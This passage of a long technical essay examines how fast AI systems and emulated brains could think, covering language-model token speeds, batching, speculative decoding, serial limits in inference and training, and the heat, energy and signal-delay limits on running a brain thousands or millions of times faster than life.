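At that speed, a token takes 291 microseconds. If all the chips in the rack read at once, they could deliver the model's 31 gigabytes of weights in less than one microsecond. Almost all of the time must therefore go on something else, presumably on arithmetic, the long context and passing results between chips. A message from one chip to the next takes 0.35 microseconds, so a model with 60 layers and four exchanges in each would spend at least 84 microseconds on messages alone. The HC1 avoids these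 messages because its whole model fits on one chip. At 17,000 tokens a second, it gets through each of the model's 32 layers in 1.8 microseconds, less time than a group of GPUs needs to synchronise once. (These breakdowns are calculated, and the 60 layers are an assumption.)

Leading models run more slowly. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's own blog, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Opus 4.8's fast mode. That implies about 68 and 150 tokens a second for the two Anthropic models. A trillion weights of one byte each would fill 23 Cerebras wafers or about 2,000 Groq chips, and each extra chip adds another point where a token can be delayed.

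Davies and colleagues at Nvidia calculated in 2025 that hardware alone could bring large models to about 2,000 tokens a second per user, and that reaching 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. Results since then fit that forecast, because the only two figures above 10,000 come from smaller models, with 8 billion and 31 billion weights.

### Speed per user and users served

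A company that runs a model for one person at a time wastes most of its hardware. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that a GPU serving one user at 100 milliseconds per token would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 90% of the time. *SiFAR* (2026) explains the usual remedy, batching, in which the GPU processes requests from many users together so that they share each reading of the weights.

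Erdil derives how many users can share a reading before the arithmetic becomes the slower part. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per user, so for a chip that does $C$ operations a second and weights of $p$ bytes, the number is

$$b = \frac{p\,C}{2B}$$

An H100 does about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on one-byte numbers and reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can serve about 300 users at once before extra users slow it down much, at least when their texts are short. With long texts, the chip also has to read each user's stored context, which users cannot share.

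Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 70B running on 128 chips can generate about 2,060 tokens a second for a single user. If the same chips serve as many users as their memory allows, they generate 822,000 tokens a second in total, but each user gets only 42. With an intermediate number of users, each gets 1,913 tokens a second, and the chips produce nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same energy as they do with one user.

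Many large models split each layer into "experts" and use only a few of them for any one token. This helps a single user because the chips read only a fraction of the weights for each token. But different users' tokens use different experts. If each token uses a random sixteenth of the experts, a batch of 32 tokens uses 87% of them on average, so the chips have to read most of the weights.

### Guessing ahead and writing in parallel

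Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity to generate a single text faster. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, as it does when reading a prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. With the right rule for accepting guesses, the text is statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone.

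Suppose the large model accepts each guess with probability $a$. With $k$ guesses per pass, the average number of tokens per pass is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

With an acceptance rate of 80% and four guesses, this comes to 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the text appears 2.8 times faster. Even an unlimited number of free guesses would only make it 5 times faster. (The acceptance rate and the cost of guessing are invented for the example.)

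Nvidia now sells Groq racks to work alongside its GPUs. In one arrangement, a small model on the Groq chips guesses the next tokens and the GPUs check them. Nvidia claims that this arrangement and two other ways of dividing the work run a very large model three to five times faster than Rubin GPUs alone. Guessing helps most with predictable text, such as the end of a common phrase or a routine line of code, and least where the next token depends on a calculation that only the large model can do.

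Diffusion models generate many tokens at once. They start from noise or blanks and revise the whole passage in a series of steps. A model that produces 256 tokens in 32 steps needs an eighth as many passes as one that writes them one at a time. The steps still run in order, but *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* argues that they do not amount to a long chain of reasoning. It cites experiments in which a language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a diffusion model can solve only problems that its underlying network could in principle solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, no matter how many steps the model takes.

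That theorem covers answers of a fixed size, so it does not rule out a diffusion model that writes a long argument block by block, with each block building on the last. Such a model would again be serial, but it would generate one block at a time instead of one token.

### Compared with human speech and thought

People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read it silently at about 240. At the usual three quarters of a word per token, those rates are 3.3 and 5.3 tokens a second. *Human-Less LLM Serving* lists targets of 50 to 100 milliseconds per token for interactive services, which is two to four times as fast as people read. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware generates text about 225 times as fast as people speak, and the Groq rack about 1,000 times as fast.

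Thinking is harder to measure. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in around a billion. A fast typist, for instance, types about ten characters a second, and English carries about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable. At roughly 4 bits per token, 10 bits a second is 2.5 tokens a second, close to the speed of speech.

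Counting dependent steps gives a similar result. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with about four successive multiplications in each, or about 320 steps per token. By the hundred-step argument, a brain can take between 100 and 500 steps in half a second. By that measure, a token corresponds to roughly half a second of human perception.

This agreement is probably a coincidence, and a token is not a unit of thought. The figure of 10 bits a second measures only what people do, and a chess player who takes ten minutes to move has done far more thinking than the choice among thirty moves records. A model also uses about the same amount of computation for a comma as for the answer to a hard question, while a person can pause before an important word. Models may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance.

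A fairer comparison uses the time to finish a task. Suppose a person needs an hour for a job that a model can do with 100,000 tokens. The last column adds five minutes for running programs and waiting for test results, which a faster model would not shorten.

| Tokens per second | Time to write | Times faster than the person | With 5 minutes of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 24.5 minutes | 2.4 | 2 |
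| 750 | 2.2 minutes | 27 | 8 |
| 3,431 | 29 seconds | 124 | 11 |

A model that writes a thousand times faster than a person speaks is only 11 times faster at this job. If it needed a tenth as many tokens, the writing would take about 3 seconds, but the whole job would be only 12 times faster.

### Speeds in AI forecasts

Published forecasts often assume that advanced AI will think many times faster than people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested 10 to 100 times human speed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher running at about 50 times human thinking speed in September 2027.

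These figures are modest as writing speeds. Fifty times the speed of speech is about 170 tokens a second, and even if human thought ran at 10 tokens a second, fifty times that would be 500. GPT-5.6 Sol already exceeds both. Running very many copies at that speed is expensive but plausible, since batching them together slows each one only a little at first. But a model that writes 50 times faster than a person may not finish work 50 times faster, because that also depends on how many tokens a task needs and how much of the work is waiting. *AI 2027* allows for some of this. At an earlier stage of its scenario, a workforce of AI programmers 30 times faster than people makes algorithms improve only about four times faster, because of other bottlenecks.

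### Problems that resist parallel work

Depending on the problem, a company could run a thousand copies of a model side by side instead of making one copy faster. If parallel computing could always replace a long chain of steps, the time per token would matter much less.

P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of the input size. Many of these, like adding a long list of numbers, can be solved far faster with enough processors. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be efficiently reduced to it, so a large parallel speedup for any P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P. The standard example is working out the output of a given network of logic gates. Each gate needs the results of earlier gates, and nobody knows a general way to avoid working through them in order.

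A language model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass contains a fixed number of dependent steps, however long the question is. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* draws on earlier proofs that such a network, with limited precision and a reasonable width, can solve only problems that need a constant number of parallel rounds. As far as anyone knows, this class of problems is smaller than P. A wider network could make up for missing layers, but for some problems it would have to be exponentially wide. A model gets around the limit by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, because each token adds another pass through the layers. Generating tokens one at a time is slow, but it lets the model do long calculations that it couldn't do in a single pass.

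The paper also reports experiments by others. On four sets of mathematics problems, a model did better by writing one longer chain of reasoning than by writing several shorter ones and voting on the answer, when both methods used the same total number of tokens. On PhD-level science questions, voting stopped helping after a while, but longer chains kept improving results. On a simulated humanoid control task, a network with twice the depth did better than one with 16 times the width.

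These experiments support the hypothesis, but voting is a weak way to use parallel hardware because it fails whenever most copies make the same mistake. In mathematics with a proof checker, or programming with good tests, one correct attempt in a thousand is enough, so parallel copies are much more useful. The paper itself acknowledges that problems outside P, such as many searches for a rare solution, are limited mainly by the total amount of work.

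The theory has gaps as well. It deals with the hardest cases and with how the number of steps grows as inputs get larger. As the paper acknowledges, most cases in practice may have a parallel solution, and an approximate answer may be good enough. A P-complete problem can also allow large savings. Cutting a million dependent steps to a thousand would be very valuable, but the problem would still count as inherently serial if the steps grew with the square root of its size. The claim about mathematics is the least secure, because the paper extends it from school problems, whose steps form a small dependency graph, to olympiad problems, where much of the difficulty is finding the right approach. Many copies of a model can look for an approach at the same time, even if checking each one takes a chain of steps.

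### The same limit in training

Training a model is also a chain of steps. The model processes a batch of text, the computer works out how to adjust the weights, and the next batch has to wait for the new weights. Each batch goes forwards through all the layers and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simplified model with two multiplications per layer in each direction, each of which takes at least 9 microseconds, half for starting the calculation and half for communication. With 100 layers, one training step can't take less than

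$$4 \times 100 \times 9 \text{ microseconds} = 3.6 \text{ milliseconds}$$

A three-month run therefore has time for at most 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, that is about $9 \times 10^{15}$ tokens. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens of training text per weight, so the largest model that could finish training in time has about 440 trillion weights. Training it would take roughly $2 \times 10^{31}$ arithmetic operations. Adding more GPUs would not make such a run finish sooner.

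This wall is a long way off. In 2024 the largest training runs used around $10^{26}$ operations, and a single multiplication on a GPU took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a few microseconds of latency made no difference. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect that from about $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations, GPUs like the H100 would spend too much time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Adding GPUs would still help beyond that point, but less and less. Money may also run out before training reaches the wall, since they estimate that $10^{30}$ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

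The latency limit depends on the square of several uncertain numbers. Either cutting latency to a tenth or making batches ten times larger would raise the limit a hundredfold. Beyond a certain size, however, a larger batch no longer improves each step much, and researchers disagree about how quickly that size grows as models improve. Under the most optimistic assumption in the paper, the limit rises to $3 \times 10^{36}$ operations, which would take more energy than the world uses in a year. Shallower and wider models would also raise the limit, because the number of layers affects it as much as the batch size does.

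The paper's calculations assume groups of eight GPUs with fast links between them, while Nvidia's racks now link 72. If these fast links extended to every GPU in the cluster, the calculations show efficiency dropping at $4 \times 10^{29}$ operations instead of $2 \times 10^{28}$, with no change to the latency limit.

Training has also changed in a way that makes the speed of generation more important. Laboratories now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes long answers and the computer adjusts the weights according to how good they are. If an answer takes 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second, each round lasts at least 17 minutes, and three months have room for fewer than 8,000 rounds in sequence. More GPUs allow more answers per round but do not shorten it. Developers can start the next round before the slowest answers are finished, but the model then learns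 partly from answers that an older version of it wrote. (The lengths and speeds here are illustrative.)

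## A human brain run thousands or millions of times faster: the heat argument and the distance argument

Running an electronic copy of a human brain faster than life would make it produce more heat each second and give its signals less time to travel. Several well-known writers have proposed running such copies a thousand to a million times faster than life, and critics have mostly objected that they would produce too much heat. Distance has received less attention, although it makes the heat harder to deal with, because a machine wide enough to stay cool may be too wide for its signals to cross in time.

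### Who proposed large speed-ups

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that physics would allow a brain of the same size to compute a million times faster. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest axons carry signals at about one two-millionth of the speed of light. Each synaptic operation uses around 15,000 attojoules ($1.5 \times 10^{-14}$ joules), over a million times the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit. At a million times the speed, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds.

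In the same year, the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which mainly covers what an emulation would need to run in real time. Their estimates range from $10^{18}$ operations per second for a network of simple spiking neurons to $10^{22}$ for neurons with branches and $10^{25}$ for a network that includes the cells' chemistry. On these figures, running an emulation faster seems to require only more computing power, since a thousand times real time takes a thousand times as many operations per second.

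Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than life could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom also notes that light is about a million times faster than a jet, so to a mind running a million times faster than life, a message sent around the world would seem to take as long as a flight over the same distance does to a person.

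In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy run by emulated people, or "ems", who typically think about a thousand times faster than humans. He argues that the cost of an em rises in proportion to its speed, up to a top speed of very roughly a million times human speed, because a brain is so parallel that twice the hardware can run it twice as fast. Within that range, a faster em costs more per hour but no more per thought. Hanson's ems live in dense cities cooled through pipes that branch like blood vessels, and he expects the overhead of cooling to grow only with the logarithm of the city's size.

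Hanson's forecast that cost will rise only in proportion to speed requires nearly perfect strong scaling over many factors of ten. No simulation has come close to that. The simulation of a square millimetre of cortex reached a speed-up of 22.7 on four processors and ran slower on eight. This doesn't refute Hanson, who was writing about much later hardware, but his forecast depends on solving a problem that today's machines already have at a speed-up of 20.

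### Cannell's heat argument

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell accepts that electronic parts are a million times faster than neurons. He thinks the brain is slow because it is short of energy. Low voltage alone would not make it so slow, since he estimates that a digital circuit at the brain's 70 millivolts could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons do. If every operation already uses about as little energy as it can, running a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the power.

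Cannell assumes that a brain gives off 10 watts of heat at a top firing rate of 1 kilohertz. He spreads this heat over 100 square centimetres, which is too small an area. A ball with the volume of a brain, about 1,200 cubic centimetres, has a surface of about 550 square centimetres, so the last column gives his figures recalculated for that area.

| Top firing rate | Speed-up | Power | Heat flux in Cannell's figures (watts per square centimetre) | Heat flux over 550 square centimetres |
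|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 1 | 10 watts | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 MHz | 1,000 | 10 kilowatts | 100 | 18 |
| 1 GHz | 1 million | 10 megawatts | 100,000 | 18,000 |

He compares the middle row to a graphics card and says the last would be far hotter than the surface of the sun.

The middle row shows that, on Cannell's figures, a machine as efficient as the brain could run a thousand times faster than life on 10 kilowatts, with a heat flux no higher than that of Intel's Prescott in 2004. He doesn't dispute this, and wrote in a later discussion that AI on silicon has the advantage of thinking faster than biological brains but uses a huge amount of energy to do so. His argument is a serious objection to a speed-up of a million, but not to Hanson's typical em.

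The argument also underestimates the power needed, because it assumes that power rises only in proportion to speed. A chip that needs a higher voltage to run faster can use power in proportion to the cube of its clock rate. The argument underestimates power even more by starting from the efficiency of a brain, which no electronic machine matches. At the 13 nanojoules per synaptic event of the best cortex simulation, $10^{14}$ events a second would take 1.3 megawatts just to match the speed of a living brain.

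### The Landauer limit

Whether a machine could beat the brain's 10 watts depends partly on a law of physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink in this way, so the surroundings have to take up the difference as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, or 0.02 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt.)

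Adding two 16-bit numbers and keeping only the sum erases about 16 bits, which requires at least $5 \times 10^{-20}$ joules. A real chip uses about three million times as much. The brain's 10 watts come to at most $10^{-13}$ joules per synaptic event, which is the minimum energy for erasing about 35 million bits. (Both ratios are calculated from figures given earlier.) By this measure, both the chip and the brain use far more energy than the minimum.

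Cannell reaches a different answer because he asks how much energy a practical device would need to do a synapse's work. He argues that a bit using the bare minimum energy is wrong almost half the time, and that a reliable one needs closer to 1 electronvolt. He also treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier with a precision of about 8 bits. Random noise would swamp a signal made of a few electrons, so he estimates that this precision requires about 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each. For the whole brain, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He estimates that sending signals along the brain's wiring requires up to about 1 watt more, which brings the total to within roughly a factor of ten of what the brain uses.

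*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a forum writer who goes by DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. The energy that holds a bit reliably doesn't all have to turn into heat, because a device can recover most of it when it erases the bit. A machine doesn't have to multiply in analogue form, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, about 30,000 times less than Cannell's figure for charge carriers. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

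Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of every bit into heat, and conceded that he should always have said so. Reversible computers would recover this energy, but he doubts they will be practical any time soon. His claim is therefore that the brain is close to the limits of conventional circuits rather than the limits of physics, so it does not restrict other kinds of future machine.

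Another objection came from biology. Sending a single spike across a synapse takes thousands of molecules, and thousands of ions flow through the cell's membrane and have to be pumped out again. One commenter found it odd that such a process could be close to the most efficient possible. Cannell answered that the synapse stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it, all in one tiny device, and that the many particles provide the precision. This explains why a synapse needs more than one particle, but it doesn't show that evolution found the smallest number that would work, or that thinking needs 8 bits of precision at every synapse.

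### The prize contest

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He was impressed by Cannell's post and puzzled that so few people had discussed it. He would judge whether entries engaged with the technical claims and moved the debate forward, not who was right. The contest drew more than a hundred comments.

Much of the argument was about wires. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to copy the bit from the one before. This gives between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which matches the wires on real chips. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, rejects the model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), because the voltage on a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same time, so no part of it copies a bit from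 another. In the standard theory, the energy depends on the wire's capacitance and the square of the voltage, so a lower voltage would reduce it.

A participant called spxtr tested the tile model on a real cable. If 1 watt goes into 100 metres of a certain thick coaxial cable, 0.906 watts turn into heat on the way. The cable can in theory still carry about 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is

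$$\frac{0.906}{1.6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^5} \approx 6 \times 10^{-17} \text{ joules}$$

per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. This is good evidence against a universal minimum. It is much weaker evidence that chips can improve, because the cable is more than two centimetres thick. Cannell's answer to such examples was that thick, well-insulated wires save energy but take up far too much room inside a dense machine.

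Gietelink Oldenziel announced the result in July 2023 in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil each received 150 dollars. Erdil later wrote the analysis of language-model speeds discussed in the last section. Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes his judgement as a layman's, had gone from being very sympathetic to Cannell's view to "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in hardware design sensible.

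The winners weakened the claim that nothing conventional can beat the brain by much, but they did not show how to build something that does. Byrnes thought the dispute over wires didn't directly matter for the risks of AI. The dispute also matters little for running a brain a thousand times faster. A machine at Cannell's proposed limits would need about 10 kilowatts for that speed, and if he is wrong about the limits, a better machine may need less.

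### Hotter than the sun

Cannell's comparison with the sun comes from the law for a body that loses heat only by radiation. Such a body gets hotter until it radiates as much heat as it produces, and its temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat flux. But blood carries most of the heat out of a brain, and metal and moving air or water carry most of it away from a chip. Applied to a graphics card at 100 watts per square centimetre, the law gives about 1,780 °C (by my calculation), which is hot enough to melt silicon.

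When a commenter asked why the post included the law, Cannell said it gave the temperature without active cooling, and agreed that the heat flux already described what mattered. The heat flux is still a problem without the comparison to the sun, because a brain running a million times faster than a human one, at the same size and efficiency, would have to get rid of 10 megawatts.

Water could carry away that much heat. One commenter imagined it flowing at 100 metres a second through branching pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres and warming from 0 to 100 °C, which would remove 400 megawatts. A slower flow would be enough for 10 megawatts. The machine could be a block with the volume of a brain, made of silicon slices a tenth of a millimetre thick, with water channels of the same thickness between them. The slices would have a total area of about 60,000 square centimetres,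 so each square centimetre would produce 167 watts, not much more than Prescott did. If the water warmed by 50 degrees, the block would need 48 litres a second, flowing through the channels at about 8.5 metres a second.

That is just about possible on paper, and it supports Hanson's proposal for branching pipes against the claim that heat alone rules out a million-fold brain. The calculation is rough and doesn't come from a source. But the block would need 10 million amperes if it ran at 1 volt, and all the wires between slices would have to cross the water. More importantly, the calculation assumes the block is as efficient as a brain. If each synaptic event took 13 nanojoules, the same block would already produce 10 megawatts of heat at 8 times the brain's speed.

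### Cheap energy

A brain runs on 10 watts because food was scarce for most of its history, and data centres don't have that problem. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* said that birds fly further on a calorie than planes do, but planes cross the Atlantic faster, and fuel is cheap enough that passengers don't mind. A reply to the prize announcement argued that even if an artificial mind used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than a worker on the minimum wage.

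Cannell largely agreed. He estimated that a brain-sized network on GPUs would use about 1 kilowatt per copy, costing 2,000 dollars a year for power and cooling. He said energy was probably not a tight economic constraint on the first human-level AI, but he expects it to become one as the number of AIs grows. By his figures, all the power the world produces would run only 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each.

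When power rises in proportion to speed, each thought takes the same energy at any speed. A machine as efficient as a brain, running at 10 kilowatts, uses about 8,800 dollars of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It does a thousand years of thinking in that year, so each year of thinking costs less than 9 dollars. At 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, each would cost about 1.1 million dollars, whatever the speed. I calculated these prices myself. Cheap energy is a good answer to Cannell for hardware up to a few thousand times less efficient than a brain, but the best cortex simulation is about 130,000 times less efficient.

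### Many copies or one fast copy

Cannell also makes an argument that doesn't depend on physical limits. He estimates that a 2021 GPU could do about as many operations a second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. It therefore takes about 1,000 GPUs to hold one brain-sized network. Together they can do enough operations a second to run about 1,000 copies of it, but they can't use that capacity to run one copy 1,000 times faster.

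As with language models, many copies can share each reading of the connection strengths from memory, but a single copy has to wait for a full reading at every step. A network with $10^{14}$ connections of one byte each fills 1,000 GPUs that hold 100 gigabytes each. At 4 terabytes a second, each GPU takes 25 milliseconds to read its full memory. If one step of the network represents 10 milliseconds of brain time, a single copy runs at 0.4 times the speed of life, even though the GPUs' arithmetic units are almost idle.

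More GPUs do help, because each then holds and reads a smaller share. In the table, the GPUs also need 10 microseconds after every step to exchange results. The last column uses Erdil's formula for sharing one reading among several users, which gives 250 copies per 1,000 GPUs at $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. (The machine is hypothetical and all the figures are my own.)

| GPUs | Time per step for one copy (milliseconds) | Speed-up of one copy | Or: copies at 0.4 times the speed of life |
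|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.4 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.26 | 38 | 25,000 |
| 1 million | 0.035 | 290 | 250,000 |

Cannell went too far in telling a commenter that a million GPUs would give more copies, not a thousand-fold speed-up, and that faster thought is "not how it works at all". In this example, a million GPUs run one copy several hundred times faster than a thousand do, although 10 microseconds is an optimistic time for a million GPUs to exchange any data. But each year of a fast copy's life costs at least 250 times as much as a year of a slow one's, so Hanson's rule that speed costs nothing extra per thought fails on this kind of machine.

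At one spike a second, only about 1% of the neurons in a real brain fire in any 10 milliseconds, so a program that read only their synapses could in principle be up to 100 times faster than this example. Copies would then be less of a benefit, because different neurons would fire in each copy and the copies could share fewer readings. GPUs are also bad at such scattered reading, as the Digital Brain showed.

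The number 1,000 is doubtful for another reason. A comment on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that a GPU's operations per second precisely measure what it delivers, while "synaptic operations" per second describe the brain's inner workings. Equating the two gives an estimate of how hard it might be to imitate the brain's mechanism, not of how much computing the brain's abilities require.

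Hardware that stores each connection next to the circuit that uses it has no memory reads to share between copies of a brain, so running copies together gains nothing. Cannell thinks only such brain-like designs will run a brain-sized network much faster than life, and he mentions 100 times human speed as a possibility. BrainScaleS works this way and runs at 1,000 times biological speed, but with a few hundred neurons per chip.

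How much the difference matters depends on the work. Cannell argues that for training a network, 1,000 copies are nearly as good as a 1,000-fold speed-up, because they can pool what they learn and gather a human lifetime of experience in about a month. That works for artificial networks, whose copies can average their changes, but nobody knows how to merge the memories of two copies of a person. A thousand copies of a mathematician could try a thousand approaches to a problem in a month, but none would have thought about it for more than a month. Hanson's ems copy themselves freely for short tasks, which suits work that can be divided, and pay to run faster when the work has to be done by a single mind.

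### Whether a fast mind has to resemble a brain

Cannell thinks a machine is unlikely to gain much speed by using a different method from the brain's. People recognise a picture in a dozen to a hundred steps, which he takes to be close to the fewest possible. He concludes that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain "on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate". Even if he is right, this does not establish how much faster than people either would be.

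One commenter doubted that the brain's short chains of steps are best for a machine. A program that has to find the sine of a number in two clock cycles must look up the answer in an enormous table. With 200 cycles, it can calculate the answer using almost no memory. Neurons are so slow that evolution could never have used a method with a thousand steps in a row for seeing, even one that took far fewer operations in total, but a computer could use such a method.

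Cannell replied that fetching data from a distance takes energy, so methods that use more memory and keep it close by usually work better. That is true of much of what brains do, and his point about vision is plausible, since artificial networks trained on images have developed early stages similar to the brain's. His argument is less convincing for planning and proof, where people already use computers for the long chains of steps. A mind with a fast serial processor attached might need less hardware than a brain, but it would no longer be an emulation.

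### Spreading the machine out

A comment on Cannell's later essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) suggested that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". More floor space makes heat easier to remove. Cannell's post has a partial answer, that longer wires use more energy. The bigger problem for speed is that signals take longer to cross a larger machine.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how large a system can be if a signal has to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. A biological brain would have to be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic one with optical links could be about 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet. But if the electronic mind runs a million times faster than a biological brain, its signals have a millionth of the time, so it can be only about a metre across.

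The two limits combine into a single formula. It comes from no source, and it is an idealised upper bound. Let $P$ be the power the machine would use at the speed of life, $q$ the heat that cooling can remove per square metre of floor, $v$ the speed of its signals, and $T$ the time a signal takes to cross a living brain. At a speed-up of $S$, the machine makes $SP$ watts, so it needs a floor area of at least $SP/q$. If the floor is square, each side has the length

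$$L = \sqrt{\frac{SP}{q}}$$

A signal needs $L/v$ to cross it and has only $T/S$ to do so. Setting $L/v \le T/S$ and rearranging gives

$$S^{1.5} \le T\,v\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{P}}$$

The table uses a crossing time of 10 milliseconds and a signal speed of $10^8$ metres a second, a third of the speed of light. A $q$ of $10^6$ watts per square metre is the heat from chips as hot as Prescott laid edge to edge, and $10^4$ is roughly the heat from one 10-kilowatt rack per square metre. The last column adds a fixed delay of 1 microsecond to each crossing, about the time one hop takes between nodes of a modern supercomputer.

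| Power at the speed of life | Heat removed (watts per square metre) | Largest speed-up | Total power | Width | Largest speed-up with 1 microsecond of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watts (as efficient as a brain) | $10^6$ | 370,000 | 7 megawatts | 2.7 metres | 10,000 |
| 1.3 megawatts (13 nanojoules per synaptic event) | $10^6$ | 9,000 | 12 gigawatts | 110 metres | 5,400 |
| 1.3 megawatts | $10^4$ | 2,000 | 2.6 gigawatts | 510 metres | 1,700 |

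Running one mind this way would take twelve gigawatts, about the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. With the energy use of today's best simulation, the bound on speed is still thousands of times faster than life, but nobody would pay for the power. With the brain's efficiency, the power would be affordable, and signal delay would limit the speed. One microsecond of routing delay lowers the bound from 370,000 times faster than life to 10,000.

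Better cooling raises the bound slowly, because $S$ grows only with the cube root of $q$. Ten times the cooling, or ten floors instead of one, gives 2.15 times the speed. The Pentium 4 followed the same cube root because of its voltage, whereas the cause here is the size of the machine. Cutting $P$ to a tenth raises the speed by the same factor and also cuts power use to about a fifth. The bound depends more strongly on signal speed and delay. Wires with repeaters on a chip carry signals at about an eighth of the speed in the table, which would reduce every bound to a quarter.

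### Short connections and long messages

The choice of 10 milliseconds is debatable too. Signals in the fastest axons cross the brain in a millisecond or two, but signals in many others take much longer. If the emulation had to match a crossing time of 1 millisecond, the three bounds would fall to about 79,000, 2,000 and 430.

Most connections are much shorter than the brain is wide, and a good layout would keep neighbouring neurons together. In the 110-metre machine, neurons with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds between them, a hundredth of the crossing time, would have to sit within a hundredth of the machine's width, or about a metre, of each other. There is room for that, but at a speed-up of 9,000 the 0.1 milliseconds last only 11 nanoseconds, and one read from ordinary main memory takes 82 nanoseconds. A machine that had to make such a read before delivering each of these spikes could not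 exceed a speed-up of about 1,200, however well it was cooled. Putting memory on the chip or beside each synapse avoids this but requires more silicon.

Long messages also threaten the assumption of 20 watts. A brain whose neurons fire once a second sends about $10^{11}$ spikes a second, so 20 watts leave 200 picojoules for each spike and everything it sets off at its thousand or more synapses. To name one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits. Sending them one metre through wires at 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre would use 3,700 picojoules. Cannell cites an optical link that uses 5 picojoules per bit at any distance within a machine, which would bring the cost down to 185, still nearly the whole budget for a single message. A 2.7-metre machine on the brain's energy budget would therefore need far better links than these, or would have to send most spikes only a few centimetres. (This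 too is my own estimate.)

Signal delay also limits how far apart two fast minds can be and still converse at a normal rhythm. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between one speaker and the next. Over optical fibre, two minds running at normal speed can answer each other that quickly from up to 20,000 kilometres apart, halfway around the world. At a speed-up of 1,000 the limit falls to 20 kilometres, and at a million to 20 metres.

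## Superconducting, reversible and optical hardware

Running one human brain thousands of times faster than life on today's chips would use gigawatts of power, and signal delay would still limit its speed. Several kinds of hardware might ease one of these problems. Superconducting circuits switch faster and use far less energy per switch. Reversible circuits save energy by switching slowly, and optical links carry data over a distance with less heat. The value of all three depends partly on how much ordinary silicon can still improve.

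### The room left in silicon

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how efficient CMOS, the standard kind of silicon circuit, could become. They add up the energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires in one 4-bit operation. They assume that a reliable transistor needs between $3 \times 10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$ joules per switch, and that one operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches. They also assume that each switch charges 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Random draws from these ranges give a typical limit of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit numbers, that is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100.

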